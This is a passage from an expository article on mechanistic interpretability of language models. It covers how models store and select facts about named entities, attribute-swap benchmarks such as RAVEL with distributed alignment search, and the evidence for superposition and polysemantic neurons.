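The version with an MLP selects a fact by gating, and the version without one selects it by changing which heads attend to the name.

Storing every answer at the name takes much more space when questions form chains, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in one pass from the embedding of x, a model must store an answer there for every pair of relations, so the embedding's size grows with R² instead of R, where R is the number of relations. A model can avoid this with an MLP wide enough to store all the facts, or by writing out the intermediate step. Once it has written the wife's name, it can look up that name's embedding and select her mother from it in the same way.

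### What small models learn from random facts

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained single-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. The models memorised every fact once the embeddings had at least 128 dimensions. The theorem's construction would use 1,153 dimensions for 16 relations, so the trained solution was much more compact.

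For comparison, models trained with their subject embeddings fixed at random values needed 512 dimensions to memorise 16 relations, because they had to store the facts in their other weights.

In the models with learned embeddings, a separate linear map for each relation recovered the attribute almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. Maps from random embeddings did no better than chance. So the learned embeddings appear to store the attributes as a sum, as in the theorem, though not necessarily in separate blocks.

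A freeze-and-swap test checked whether the rest of the model had learned to select facts or had memorised them. The researchers froze a trained model, gave every subject new random attributes, and calculated new subject embeddings without any training:

new embedding = (new attribute vectors) · W⁺

W places the linear maps for all the relations side by side, and its pseudoinverse W⁺ gives the smallest embedding from which those maps would recover the new attributes. The frozen model answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts correctly. It should have scored at chance if its MLP had stored the old facts, and the models with fixed random embeddings did score close to chance on the same test.

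When the models had too few dimensions, most of their errors were in selection. At 48 dimensions and 16 relations, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the right subject, which would happen only 0.4% of the time by chance. This is like answering a question about Jordan Ellis's home with her birthplace. The right answer was typically still among the top three candidates. For a model with random embeddings and similar accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

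### Attributes at names in pretrained models

None of this establishes that a language model trained on ordinary text works the same way. For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only preliminary evidence from probes. Using five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, they trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the output direction of the answer's first token from the activation at a name.

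The probes' score was their mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if a probe ranks the right token first among the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the results. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. On a separate set of Wikipedia facts the models could already recall, the probes' first choice was right 53–55% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14–18% of the time.

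The answers were much harder to recover from the embedding table than in the toy models. For people, the score there was 0.44, and part of that may come from the names themselves, since a first name often indicates gender. The layers where recovery worked best were usually in the second half of the network. If real models use this arrangement, they mostly build it over many layers instead of keeping it in the embedding.

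These probes show that many attributes are linearly recoverable from one activation, but not that a pretrained model has a selector like the one in the toy models. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational. Their theory also leaves out ambiguous names, so it doesn't predict what should be stored at "Jordan" alone.

### How the question changes which heads read the name

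Interventions on pretrained models come closer to showing how selection works. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used facts that change from year to year, so the subject and relation alone don't determine the answer. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid", but if the year is changed to 2020, the answer should be "Juventus". The study kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for years with different answers.

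In these prompts the year comes before the name, so heads at the name can attend to it. To test whether the year changes the activation there, the researchers ran a prompt with one year and replaced the activation at the name's last token with the one from a prompt with another year. In the Ronaldo example, this would move the 2010 activation into the 2020 prompt. In all four models, the logit rose for the inserted year's answer, fell for the original year's answer, and barely changed for other years' answers.

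The effect could have come from a general signal for "2010" shared by every person. Niwa and colleagues tested this by estimating such a signal from other subjects and adding it to the activation. This recovered at most about a quarter as much of the difference between the two years as the real activation did. So the year mostly changed something specific to that person, before any later head read the name.

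The relation comes after the name, so it can't change the activation there, but it does change which heads read it. The researchers replaced "played for" with another relation of the same length, such as "was attending". In each layer, they calculated every head's share of the attention that the final position paid to the name, and compared the shares under the two questions:

D = ½ · sum over heads of |share under original question − share under new question|

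D is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if the two questions use entirely different heads. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation gave a larger D than changing the year.

A head can change its attention without affecting the answer, so Niwa and colleagues also tested whether these heads matter. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the name depended most on the relation, using one part of the data, and tested them on the rest. They removed only what these heads copied from the name to the final position. This changed the model's top prediction in the following share of prompts:

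| Model | Prompts changed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% |
| Ministral-8B | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% |

Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, with contributions as close in size as possible, changed 8–12% of predictions. Removing the heads most sensitive to the year changed 2–5% of them. The sizes may not have matched closely where the selected heads were the largest contributors in their layer, but the gap is wide enough that size alone is unlikely to explain it.

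These results resemble the version of the theorem with one head per relation, in which the question determines which heads attend to the name. The resemblance is partial, because Niwa and colleagues measured how much each head attended to the name but not which attribute it copied. In Pythia, the head that raised "basketball" did so even when the question asked for a country. Changes in attention probably strengthen the right fact relative to the others without completely removing them.

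The year also has a second route to the answer, which bypasses the name. From the middle layers onward, heads at the final position attend to the year directly, though the model still has to get the player from the name. To isolate this route, the researchers took the difference between what the final position copied from the two years and added it to the run for one of them. This recovered 37–49% of the gap between the two runs, measured as the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. When they held the MLPs at the final position fixed, the same addition recovered at most 1%.

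The information that the final position copies from "2010" therefore barely favours one club until the MLPs process it. This is consistent with gating, in which a neuron combines the year with information about the player.

The effects of the two routes are nearly additive. The gains with only one route open at a time summed to within 7% of the gain with both open, and closing the route through the name did not strengthen the direct one. Together, the routes accounted for 69–90% of the year's total effect. The route through the name supplied 64–75% of their combined effect for questions about positions a person held, but 20–46% for questions about sports teams.

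All the prompts were in English and put the year before the name, which the route through the name requires.

### Facts spread over several layers

Heads in different layers read different versions of the activation at a name. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

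They first looked for the layer after which the name needs no further processing. They copied the activation at the name from one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, it did so from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

They then tested which of the layers up to that point the model needed. The activation for Merkel skipped the layers under test, and those layers received activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name instead. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers. Repeating this gave a path, a list of layers that together were enough to produce the answer. Paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For nearly all the facts, no single layer was enough to produce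 the answer.

For about four in five prompts, Hochman and colleagues found another path that gave the same answer. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The researchers don't know whether a model ever uses them in an ordinary run or they are leftovers from training. Either way, a layer may play a part in normal recall even if removing it doesn't harm the answer.

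The activation at the end of a path was often insufficient without the earlier activations. When the researchers used it in all later layers but filled the earlier layers with activations for Bill Gates, Llama failed on 45% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. Some of these failures may have occurred because later tokens picked up information about Gates. But when the researchers put Merkel's activation from the end of the path into every layer, the failure rates were still 37% and 63%. An activation from a later layer may not work properly in an early one, which could also have caused some failures. Still, the results suggest that the words after a name take information from it at several layers, and that no single vector holds everything they need.

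A model can also recall a fact about someone when a test fails to recover that person's identity from its activations. Hochman and colleagues inserted the activations along each path into a prompt designed to make the model reproduce an entity's name. For names of more than one token, Llama reproduced the full name at some point along the path in only 13% of cases, and Qwen in 9%. This would be unsurprising in the toy construction, where the embedding of Jordan Ellis contains the codes for Lima and Oslo but no separate code for her.

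The test could easily miss information about identity, because it requires the model to spell out a whole name from one activation. Sakata and colleagues found that 20 dimensions were enough to separate thousands of entities in Llama-2 7B. A model could distinguish Merkel from everyone else in this way without holding her name in a form it can reproduce.

### How much the name supplies

Much of the information that attention heads bring to the final position comes from other words. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied sentences that link two entities, such as a parent and a child, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the model wrote the second entity, and trained probes on these outputs to identify which of five relations the sentence expressed.

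The probes were right about 90% of the time in all four models when given the full output of each head. They were right about 65% of the time when given only the part that each head had copied from the last token of the first entity, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of that 65% may come from the type of entity, because a person can have a child and a river can't. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the researchers added the heads' contributions from that token together, so knowing which head carried the information helps a little.

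The probes classified relations rather than answers, so these figures don't measure how much of the answer comes from the name. But they fit the finding in Pythia that the words of the question contribute separately, through relation heads. A name's activation can hold many attributes, and the question influences which heads read it, but the answer also depends on contributions that don't pass through the name.

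A single activation at a name may not serve every question, because the question can come before the name. Most of the prompts that Hochman and colleagues used put the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Heads at "Merkel" can then attend to "mother tongue", so the layers they identified may have retrieved that one fact rather than a general set of facts about her. They saw no strong effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the name first. Similarly, in "The capital of Jordan is", the activation at "Jordan" may already favour "Amman" before any later head reads it.

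## Can one property be changed without changing the others?

A model that can answer questions about Paris's country and language might hold the two facts in separate parts of the activation at "Paris". Alternatively, the activation might record only which city this is, and later components might work out each answer from that. To distinguish these cases, researchers replace only the part they think holds the country. If the two facts are separate, the model's answer about the country should change and its answer about the language should not.

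A probe can detect a property whether or not that property can be changed separately. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on activations from layer 7 of Llama2-7B for *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity. The probes recovered Nobel laureates' birth years with close to 100% accuracy when new sentences mentioned laureates from the training data, but with only 1% accuracy for new laureates. The probes had probably learned to recognise each person's activation and memorised the year that went with it.

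The researchers also looked for the subspace that such probes rely on and swapped it between laureates. The model then gave the other laureate's birth year in only 0.8% of cases. No other method they tried got above 12.3%.

### One swap, several questions

The swap is an interchange intervention, which gives part of an activation the value it has on another input. To test a candidate country subspace, a researcher follows these steps:

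1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo", at a chosen layer.
2. Run it on a question about Paris, up to the same layer.
3. At the last token of "Paris", replace the part of the activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from Tokyo.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, the third step computes

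new activation = x(Paris) − x(Paris) · P + x(Tokyo) · P

The researcher repeats this for several questions. After a successful swap, the model should complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but it should still put Paris in Europe and say that people there speak French. *SAEBench* (2025), which runs the same test on sparse autoencoders, uses almost the same example.

Each part of the new activation has a value that the model produces on real text, which isn't true of the very large additions in some steering experiments. But real text might never produce that combination of values.

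Huang and colleagues score a swap in two ways. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute to which the model gives the source city's answer. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about another attribute to which the model still gives the original city's answer, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

These invented results come from four swaps of a candidate country subspace. The cities in each pair differ in country, continent and language, so any unwanted change would be visible.

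| Swap | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo into Paris | Japan | Europe | Japanese (wrong) |
| Oslo into Cairo | Norway | Africa | Arabic |
| Berlin into Lima | Germany | Europe (wrong) | German (wrong) |
| Rome into Toronto | Canada (wrong) | North America | English |

The country changed as intended in three of four swaps, so Cause is 0.75. The continent stayed the same in three swaps and the language in two, so Iso is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, about 0.69.

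A swap that does nothing would have a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, for a Disentangle score of 0.5. Replacing the whole activation would also score 0.5 if it turned every answer about Paris into the answer for Tokyo. A method therefore has to score well above 0.5 to provide much evidence of separate parts.

### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns the subspace by training on interventions. It starts with a fixed number of random directions at right angles to one another. For each training pair, it swaps the part of the activation along those directions and checks how much probability the model gives to the source city's answer. It then adjusts the directions to raise that probability, and leaves the model's own weights alone. For the Paris example, it minimises

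loss = −log P(Japan)

where P(Japan) is the probability of "Japan" after the swap.

Nothing in this loss discourages DAS from choosing a subspace that also holds the language, or even everything about the city. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term, in a version they call multi-task DAS:

loss = −log P(Japan) − average of log P(original answer) over the other attributes

The original answer to the language question is "French". The first term rewards changing the country, and the second rewards leaving everything else unchanged.

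### What RAVEL found

RAVEL covers five types of entity:

| Entity | Attributes |
|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

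Huang and colleagues ran their tests in Llama2-7B with 2,800 of these entities, which they chose because the model usually answered questions about them correctly. One test used entities left out of the method's training, and another used entities from the training set in new prompts. The researchers made every swap at the last token of the entity's name.

Besides DAS, they tested several ways to choose what to swap. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder supplies a larger dictionary of directions. For both, a classifier then selected the ones that predict the attribute. Another method used the subspace that linear probes rely on. Masking learns, again from interventions, which individual coordinates of the activation to swap. The Disentangle scores, averaged over entity types and expressed as percentages, were:

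| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Replacing the whole activation scored below 50%, probably because the swap affects only one layer and one token. When processing later tokens, the model can still read the original name from earlier layers. The sparse autoencoder scored no better than expected from making no change, but it was fairly small, with 16,384 features, and reconstructed the activations imperfectly.

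The two parts of the score trade off, which the averages don't show. For the country of an unfamiliar city, ordinary DAS had a Cause of 84% but an Iso of only 30%, so it usually changed other facts too. Multi-task DAS raised Iso to 83% but lowered Cause to 66%. For language in new prompts, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90% but a Cause of only 20%, so other properties stayed the same mostly because the method failed to change the language.

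The best subspaces were often large. Multi-task DAS could score well with about 4% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, but for most attributes the researchers got better results with 512 or 2,048. Finding a subspace that fills half the activation is a much weaker result than finding a compact "country" component would be.

How well the attributes separated also depended on the layer. In the country swaps with multi-task DAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Subspaces from earlier layers did not work on unfamiliar cities. The attributes therefore become easier to separate across roughly the same layers where the model builds up facts about an entity.

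Even the best subspaces may generalise poorly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies its own diagnostic method to multi-task DAS on RAVEL and describes the learned subspace as a "fragile abstraction" that doesn't generalise beyond the training distribution.

### Attributes that determine one another

Some attributes may be hard to separate because one fact implies another. Any city in Japan is in Asia, so a model that says Paris is in Japan but still puts it in Europe is inconsistent. If the model infers the continent from the country, changing the country should also change the continent, and no choice of subspace could prevent that without interfering with the inference. Edits to a model's weights face the same difficulty. An edit that changes a city's country should also change its continent, but if the city's name is ambiguous, the edit should not change facts about anything else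 with that name.

A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Consistent with this, swapping an unfamiliar city's country with ordinary DAS left 30% of answers about its other attributes intact, while swapping its continent left 67% intact. But these figures average over all the other attributes, so they don't establish that the link between country and continent caused the difference.

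Time zones complicate the comparison because many of their names begin with a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. Some of those changes may be due to the wording of the answers rather than to what the model represents about time zones.

Multi-task DAS separated continent from the other attributes much better than ordinary DAS did, so ordinary DAS failed there partly because of how it was trained. Multi-task DAS still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These pairs were hard for all five methods trained with attribute labels or interventions, so the cause is more likely to be the model or the facts than any one method.

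A country and its main language are closely related, so the model may derive one from the other. That explanation doesn't work for latitude and longitude, because a city's latitude is little help in predicting its longitude. The cause there may be that both answers are numbers from a similar range, or that the model represents a city's location in a way that combines them. RAVEL's results don't show which.

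Verbs are an even harder case. Changing a model's past tense for "walk" to "talked" requires information that identifies the verb "talk", and the same information also gives "talks". Ordinary DAS transferred the past tense of unfamiliar verbs 92% of the time but left only 12% of their other attributes unchanged. Multi-task DAS left 88% unchanged but transferred the past tense only 1% of the time. Most English verbs form both the past tense and the "-s" form by regular rules, so storing them separately would help a model little.

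### Newer models and methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used the country, continent and language of cities as attributes. Half the questions were about the attribute that the swap targeted, and half were about another one. The score is the share of correct outcomes, so a swap that does nothing should again score about 50%.

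*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later entries for Llama-3.1 8B, including a version of DAS that adds a non-linear function called tanh. These are the scores at each method's best layer:

| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Selected SAE features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Selected coordinates | 80% | 59% | 64% |
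| DAS subspace | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| DAS with tanh | 89% | 79% | 79% |

In Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 85% on continent, 67% on country and 70% on language. Country was the hardest attribute for DAS in both models. Mueller and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the attributes are separable, though they call the Llama results weaker. But the baseline is about 50%, so the DAS results for country are evidence of only partial separation.

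This benchmark was a fairer test of SAEs than RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues used large, publicly released SAEs and used interventions to learn which features to swap. SAE features still did worse than individual coordinates on every attribute in Llama. In Gemma, they scored one point higher on continent and language but nine points lower on country.

The improvement from tanh is large, but the shared task's organisers warn that non-linear methods may be flexible enough to find features that are not in the model. Training could teach such a method to produce the answer itself, much as a flexible probe can learn to classify a property. The organisers call for more controls to rule this out.

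*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested whether an activation's region of the space carries information. Its method, MFA, learns regions without attribute labels, and a mask then selects the relevant ones. On Llama-3.1 8B, MFA scored higher than DAS on continent and came within two points of it on country and language. MFA worked about as well when it used only the regions' centres. City attributes may therefore depend partly on where an activation lies among groups of similar activations, which a single "country direction" would not describe well.

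The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scored lower than ordinary DAS for all three attributes in both models, although it beat the other published baselines in nearly every case.

### Pathways that the model does not normally use

DAS looks for any subspace that produces the desired answer. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that such a subspace may work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, discuss their toy example, a linear network whose internal state consists of three numbers. Given an input x, the network computes

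state = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 · (second number) + (third number)

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. In ordinary runs, only the third number determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

Suppose we replace only the part of the state for an input of 1 that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0), using the matching part of the other state. This adds (2, 2, 0), so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the whole state gives the same output, but here the third number stays at 1. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network normally uses this direction to carry its input to the output.

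Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Swapping one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. They thought swaps in the residual stream, like those in RAVEL, were less prone to the problem.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful, and that a well-supported case would be evidence of hidden causal structure in the model. Both sides can accept the same measurements and disagree about what they explain. An intervention can reveal what a dormant pathway in the network is capable of, but explaining how the model answered an ordinary question about Paris requires a pathway that was active during that answer.

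Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a way to measure part of the problem, by comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. The whole swap involves no training, so it provides a reference for what the model itself transmits through that place. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up:

effect of whole ≈ effect of learned part + effect of the rest

If the learned part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the rest shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

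Researchers found many cases in which an intervention learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) moved a model's answer further than replacing the whole activation did. In a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the activation along a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far. On RAVEL's city-to-language task with Llama-3.2-3B, DAS had the larger effect for all 100 test pairs. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even beyond the model's normal level of confidence. When the researchers trained DAS to match the size of the normal effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

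In earlier layers, DAS sometimes worked where swapping the whole activation did almost nothing. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the film-review task, DAS had 86% of the effect of changing the whole input, compared with 10% for swapping the whole activation. Holding attention weights fixed removed 89% of the DAS effect, so the learned direction had apparently made later heads attend to the word much more than an ordinary change of word would.

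The comparison can't detect every false positive. In the three-number example, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole swap, so the size of its effect looks normal. RAVEL's isolation test might also miss it, because a dormant pathway that changed only the country would do perfectly on both parts of the score. High scores show that researchers can control an attribute separately, but they need further tests to establish that the model ordinarily uses the part they changed.

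### Independent properties of names in a sentence

The facts in RAVEL often depend on one another, so it is useful to run the same kind of test on properties that can vary independently. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses the task Merullo and colleagues used to study GPT-2 small's inhibition heads, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". It describes each sentence by the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Any of these can change without affecting the other two.

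Many activations in the attention heads that handle this task carry both the repeated name and the order, and one head's queries carry all three properties. Makelov and colleagues modelled each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ average + v(single name) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

The vector for "Mary" as the single name is the average activation for all sentences with that property, minus the overall average. The other vectors are calculated in the same way. Because these vectors come from labelled examples, SAE features can be judged against them.

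To change the single name from Mary to Anna, they computed

new activation = activation − v(single name Mary) + v(single name Anna)

They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from a sentence about Anna. The labelled vectors allowed precise edits of this kind, and probes indicated that most information about the other properties remained intact.

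For SAEs, the researchers removed one feature and added another. They chose the features either by how close the edit came to the real activation or by how well each feature matched a label such as "the single name is Mary". They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. An SAE could have a separate feature for each combination of both names and their order. Replacing that feature might produce the right prediction, but it would overwrite all three properties instead of changing just one.

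Standard SAEs did much worse than the labelled vectors. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, came close, especially when the researchers chose features by how well the edit worked. Choosing features by their labels worked less well, so a feature that matches a property well is not always the best one for changing it.

These results are more favourable to SAEs than those on city attributes, but the task was easier. The newer SAEs learned from activations on the same kind of sentence, and the top-k version used only three features per activation, one for each property in the researchers' description. When Makelov and colleagues trained standard SAEs on general web text, the edits were even less accurate than those made with standard SAEs trained on the task. An SAE for names in ordinary text would have to represent many more properties, and the researchers would not know in advance how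 many.

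## Is a token that carries several properties evidence of superposition?

A token that carries several properties is not by itself evidence of superposition, because the features' directions can all be at right angles to each other, as in the invented "Jordan" example. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so they can hold up to 768 such directions.

Superposition depends on all the features a model represents, including those that are inactive at a given token. If a model represents 20,000 features in 768 dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, even if no more than a dozen features are active at any token.

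*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, takes its definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder (any procedure that estimates feature strengths from an activation) must be able to recover every feature's strength to within a stated error. A handful of features in a large space can meet both conditions, so the survey also counts how many features a decoder can recover per dimension. That number can exceed one only if feature directions overlap.

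A single token can carry only a small fraction of the properties a model represents. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction for storing facts, the attributes at any one name don't overlap, but the embedding table for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations uses 65,536 attribute vectors in 1,153 dimensions.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which seems to be better evidence of superposition than a token that carries several properties. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. Lawrence Chan (2024) cites this result in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, but he argues that superposition is only one possible reason neurons respond to unrelated things and describes three others.

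One is that the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features:

country = (0.71, 0.71)

player = (0.71, −0.71)

The two features' directions have a dot product of zero, so they don't overlap, and there are only as many features as dimensions. The first neuron looks polysemantic because it is active for both features, but turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature an axis of its own.

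Chan gives a similar example with multiplication. A small network can approximate x · y by computing

(x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

A neuron that helps compute x + y is active when either input is large. A researcher who varied one input at a time might call the neuron polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room for both.

Another possible cause is that the model represents some features non-linearly, so that no fixed direction corresponds to them. The third is that it memorises inputs with something like a binary code, in which no single digit has a meaning. Chan thinks the known constructions of this kind are too extreme for training to produce. He has not demonstrated any of the three in a real model, and he believes superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

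A reader commenting on the post adds that a neuron may track one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, activation along a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas would rise when the gas warms up and when two gases mix. Someone who knew little thermodynamics might think the direction responds to two unrelated things.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on models with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one neuron, and the training method then kept them there. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

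Finding more recoverable features than dimensions would be more direct evidence of superposition, but probes can inflate the count. Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that a suitable random MLP makes the logical AND of every pair of its input features approximately readable. A probe might therefore find "Michael and Jordan" in a network that never learned about Michael Jordan.

The vocabulary is probably the clearest case of superposition in a trained model. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so its token directions have to overlap, yet it can still distinguish the tokens. Shi and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who treated each token as a feature. They predicted that overlap between features should make a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/width, and found that it fell roughly as 1/width^0.91 in open language models. But they examined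 overlap only in the output matrix, so the result is only weak evidence about features such as "country" in the middle layers.

### Why rare features can share a direction

Current theory builds on the small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Each network compressed a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and tried to reconstruct the list:

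reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀ · W · f + b)

f is the list of strengths, each column of W is a feature's direction, and b is a list of biases. Because the researchers chose the features, they could see what the network did with each one. The network represented some features in their own dimensions, represented others in shared dimensions, and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and how important the features were.

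The simplest way to share is to put two features at opposite ends of one dimension, so that the activation is f₁ − f₂. ReLU of the activation then recovers f₁, and ReLU of its negative recovers f₂. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other. Both readings are correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel out. The expected squared error is

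- p, if the network stores one feature and always reads the other as 0
- 2p², if the two features share the dimension

If p is 1%, sharing cuts the error fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002. This requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best purely linear decoder accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a feature that a neuron reads almost perfectly.

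Two properties stored as opposite directions along one dimension partly cancel when both are present. This may happen even with competing meanings. "Jordan" in a given sentence usually means either the country or the player, but when it opens a text, a model may need to keep both possibilities open. With "player" at 0.9 and "country" at 0.6, the shared dimension would hold 0.3, and a part of the model reading that dimension would find a weak "player" feature and no "country" feature. Compatible properties are an even worse fit for opposite directions because they are often present together.

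### Three properties in two dimensions

The toy networks also arranged features in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The triangle is small enough to work through by hand. It puts three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

noun = (1, 0)

country = (−0.5, 0.87)

player = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If "noun" is active alone with a strength of 1, the noun reader gets 1 and the other two readers get −0.5. A threshold at zero sets the negative readings to 0, so all three readings are correct. Three features can therefore fit in two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time.

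Now give the three features the strengths they had in the earlier example, where their directions were at right angles:

noun reading = 1.0 − (0.5 × 0.6) − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

country reading = 0.6 − (0.5 × 1.0) − (0.5 × 0.9) = −0.35

player reading = 0.9 − (0.5 × 1.0) − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10

After the threshold, the value for "country" is zero and the value for "player" is nearly zero. If the directions had been at right angles, the same readers would have returned 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9.

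No reader can recover all three strengths from this activation. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the vector unchanged. For example, strengths of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 give the same vector as 0.4, 0 and 0.3. The activation preserves the differences between the strengths, but it can't show whether "country" is present.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. If the three directions are red, green and blue, a dark red and a medium salmon share one vector, because the salmon is the dark red with equal amounts of red, green and blue added. If at most two of those three can be present, each vector corresponds to only one colour, but then the model can't represent salmon or white.

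A simple reader can miss a feature even when only two are active. If "noun" is 1.0, "country" is 0.4 and "player" is absent, the country reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the threshold removes it. A decoder designed for at most two active features could still work out both strengths. A single neuron computes only one weighted sum, so it could not do this for all such combinations.

### Interference in thousands of dimensions

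In two dimensions, interference from two features can make a third unreadable. Model activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where feature directions can overlap much less. The remaining interference depends mostly on how many features are active at the token.

Suppose that k features are active, each with a strength of 1, and that their directions are random and have length 1. A reader looks for another feature, which is absent, along its own direction r. It gets

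reading = r · w₁ + r · w₂ + … + r · w_k

where w₁ to w_k are the active directions. The correct reading would be 0, so anything it gets is interference. To find its typical size:

1. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. For a random direction in d dimensions, each squared component therefore averages 1/d.
2. The dot product r · w is the component of w along r. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1/d.
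3. The k directions are independent, so their variances add up to k/d.

The typical interference, measured as a standard deviation, is therefore

√(k/d)

With 64 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is √(64/4,096) = 0.125. A present feature reads as 1, give or take about 0.125, so a threshold of 0.5 separates present from absent features quite well.

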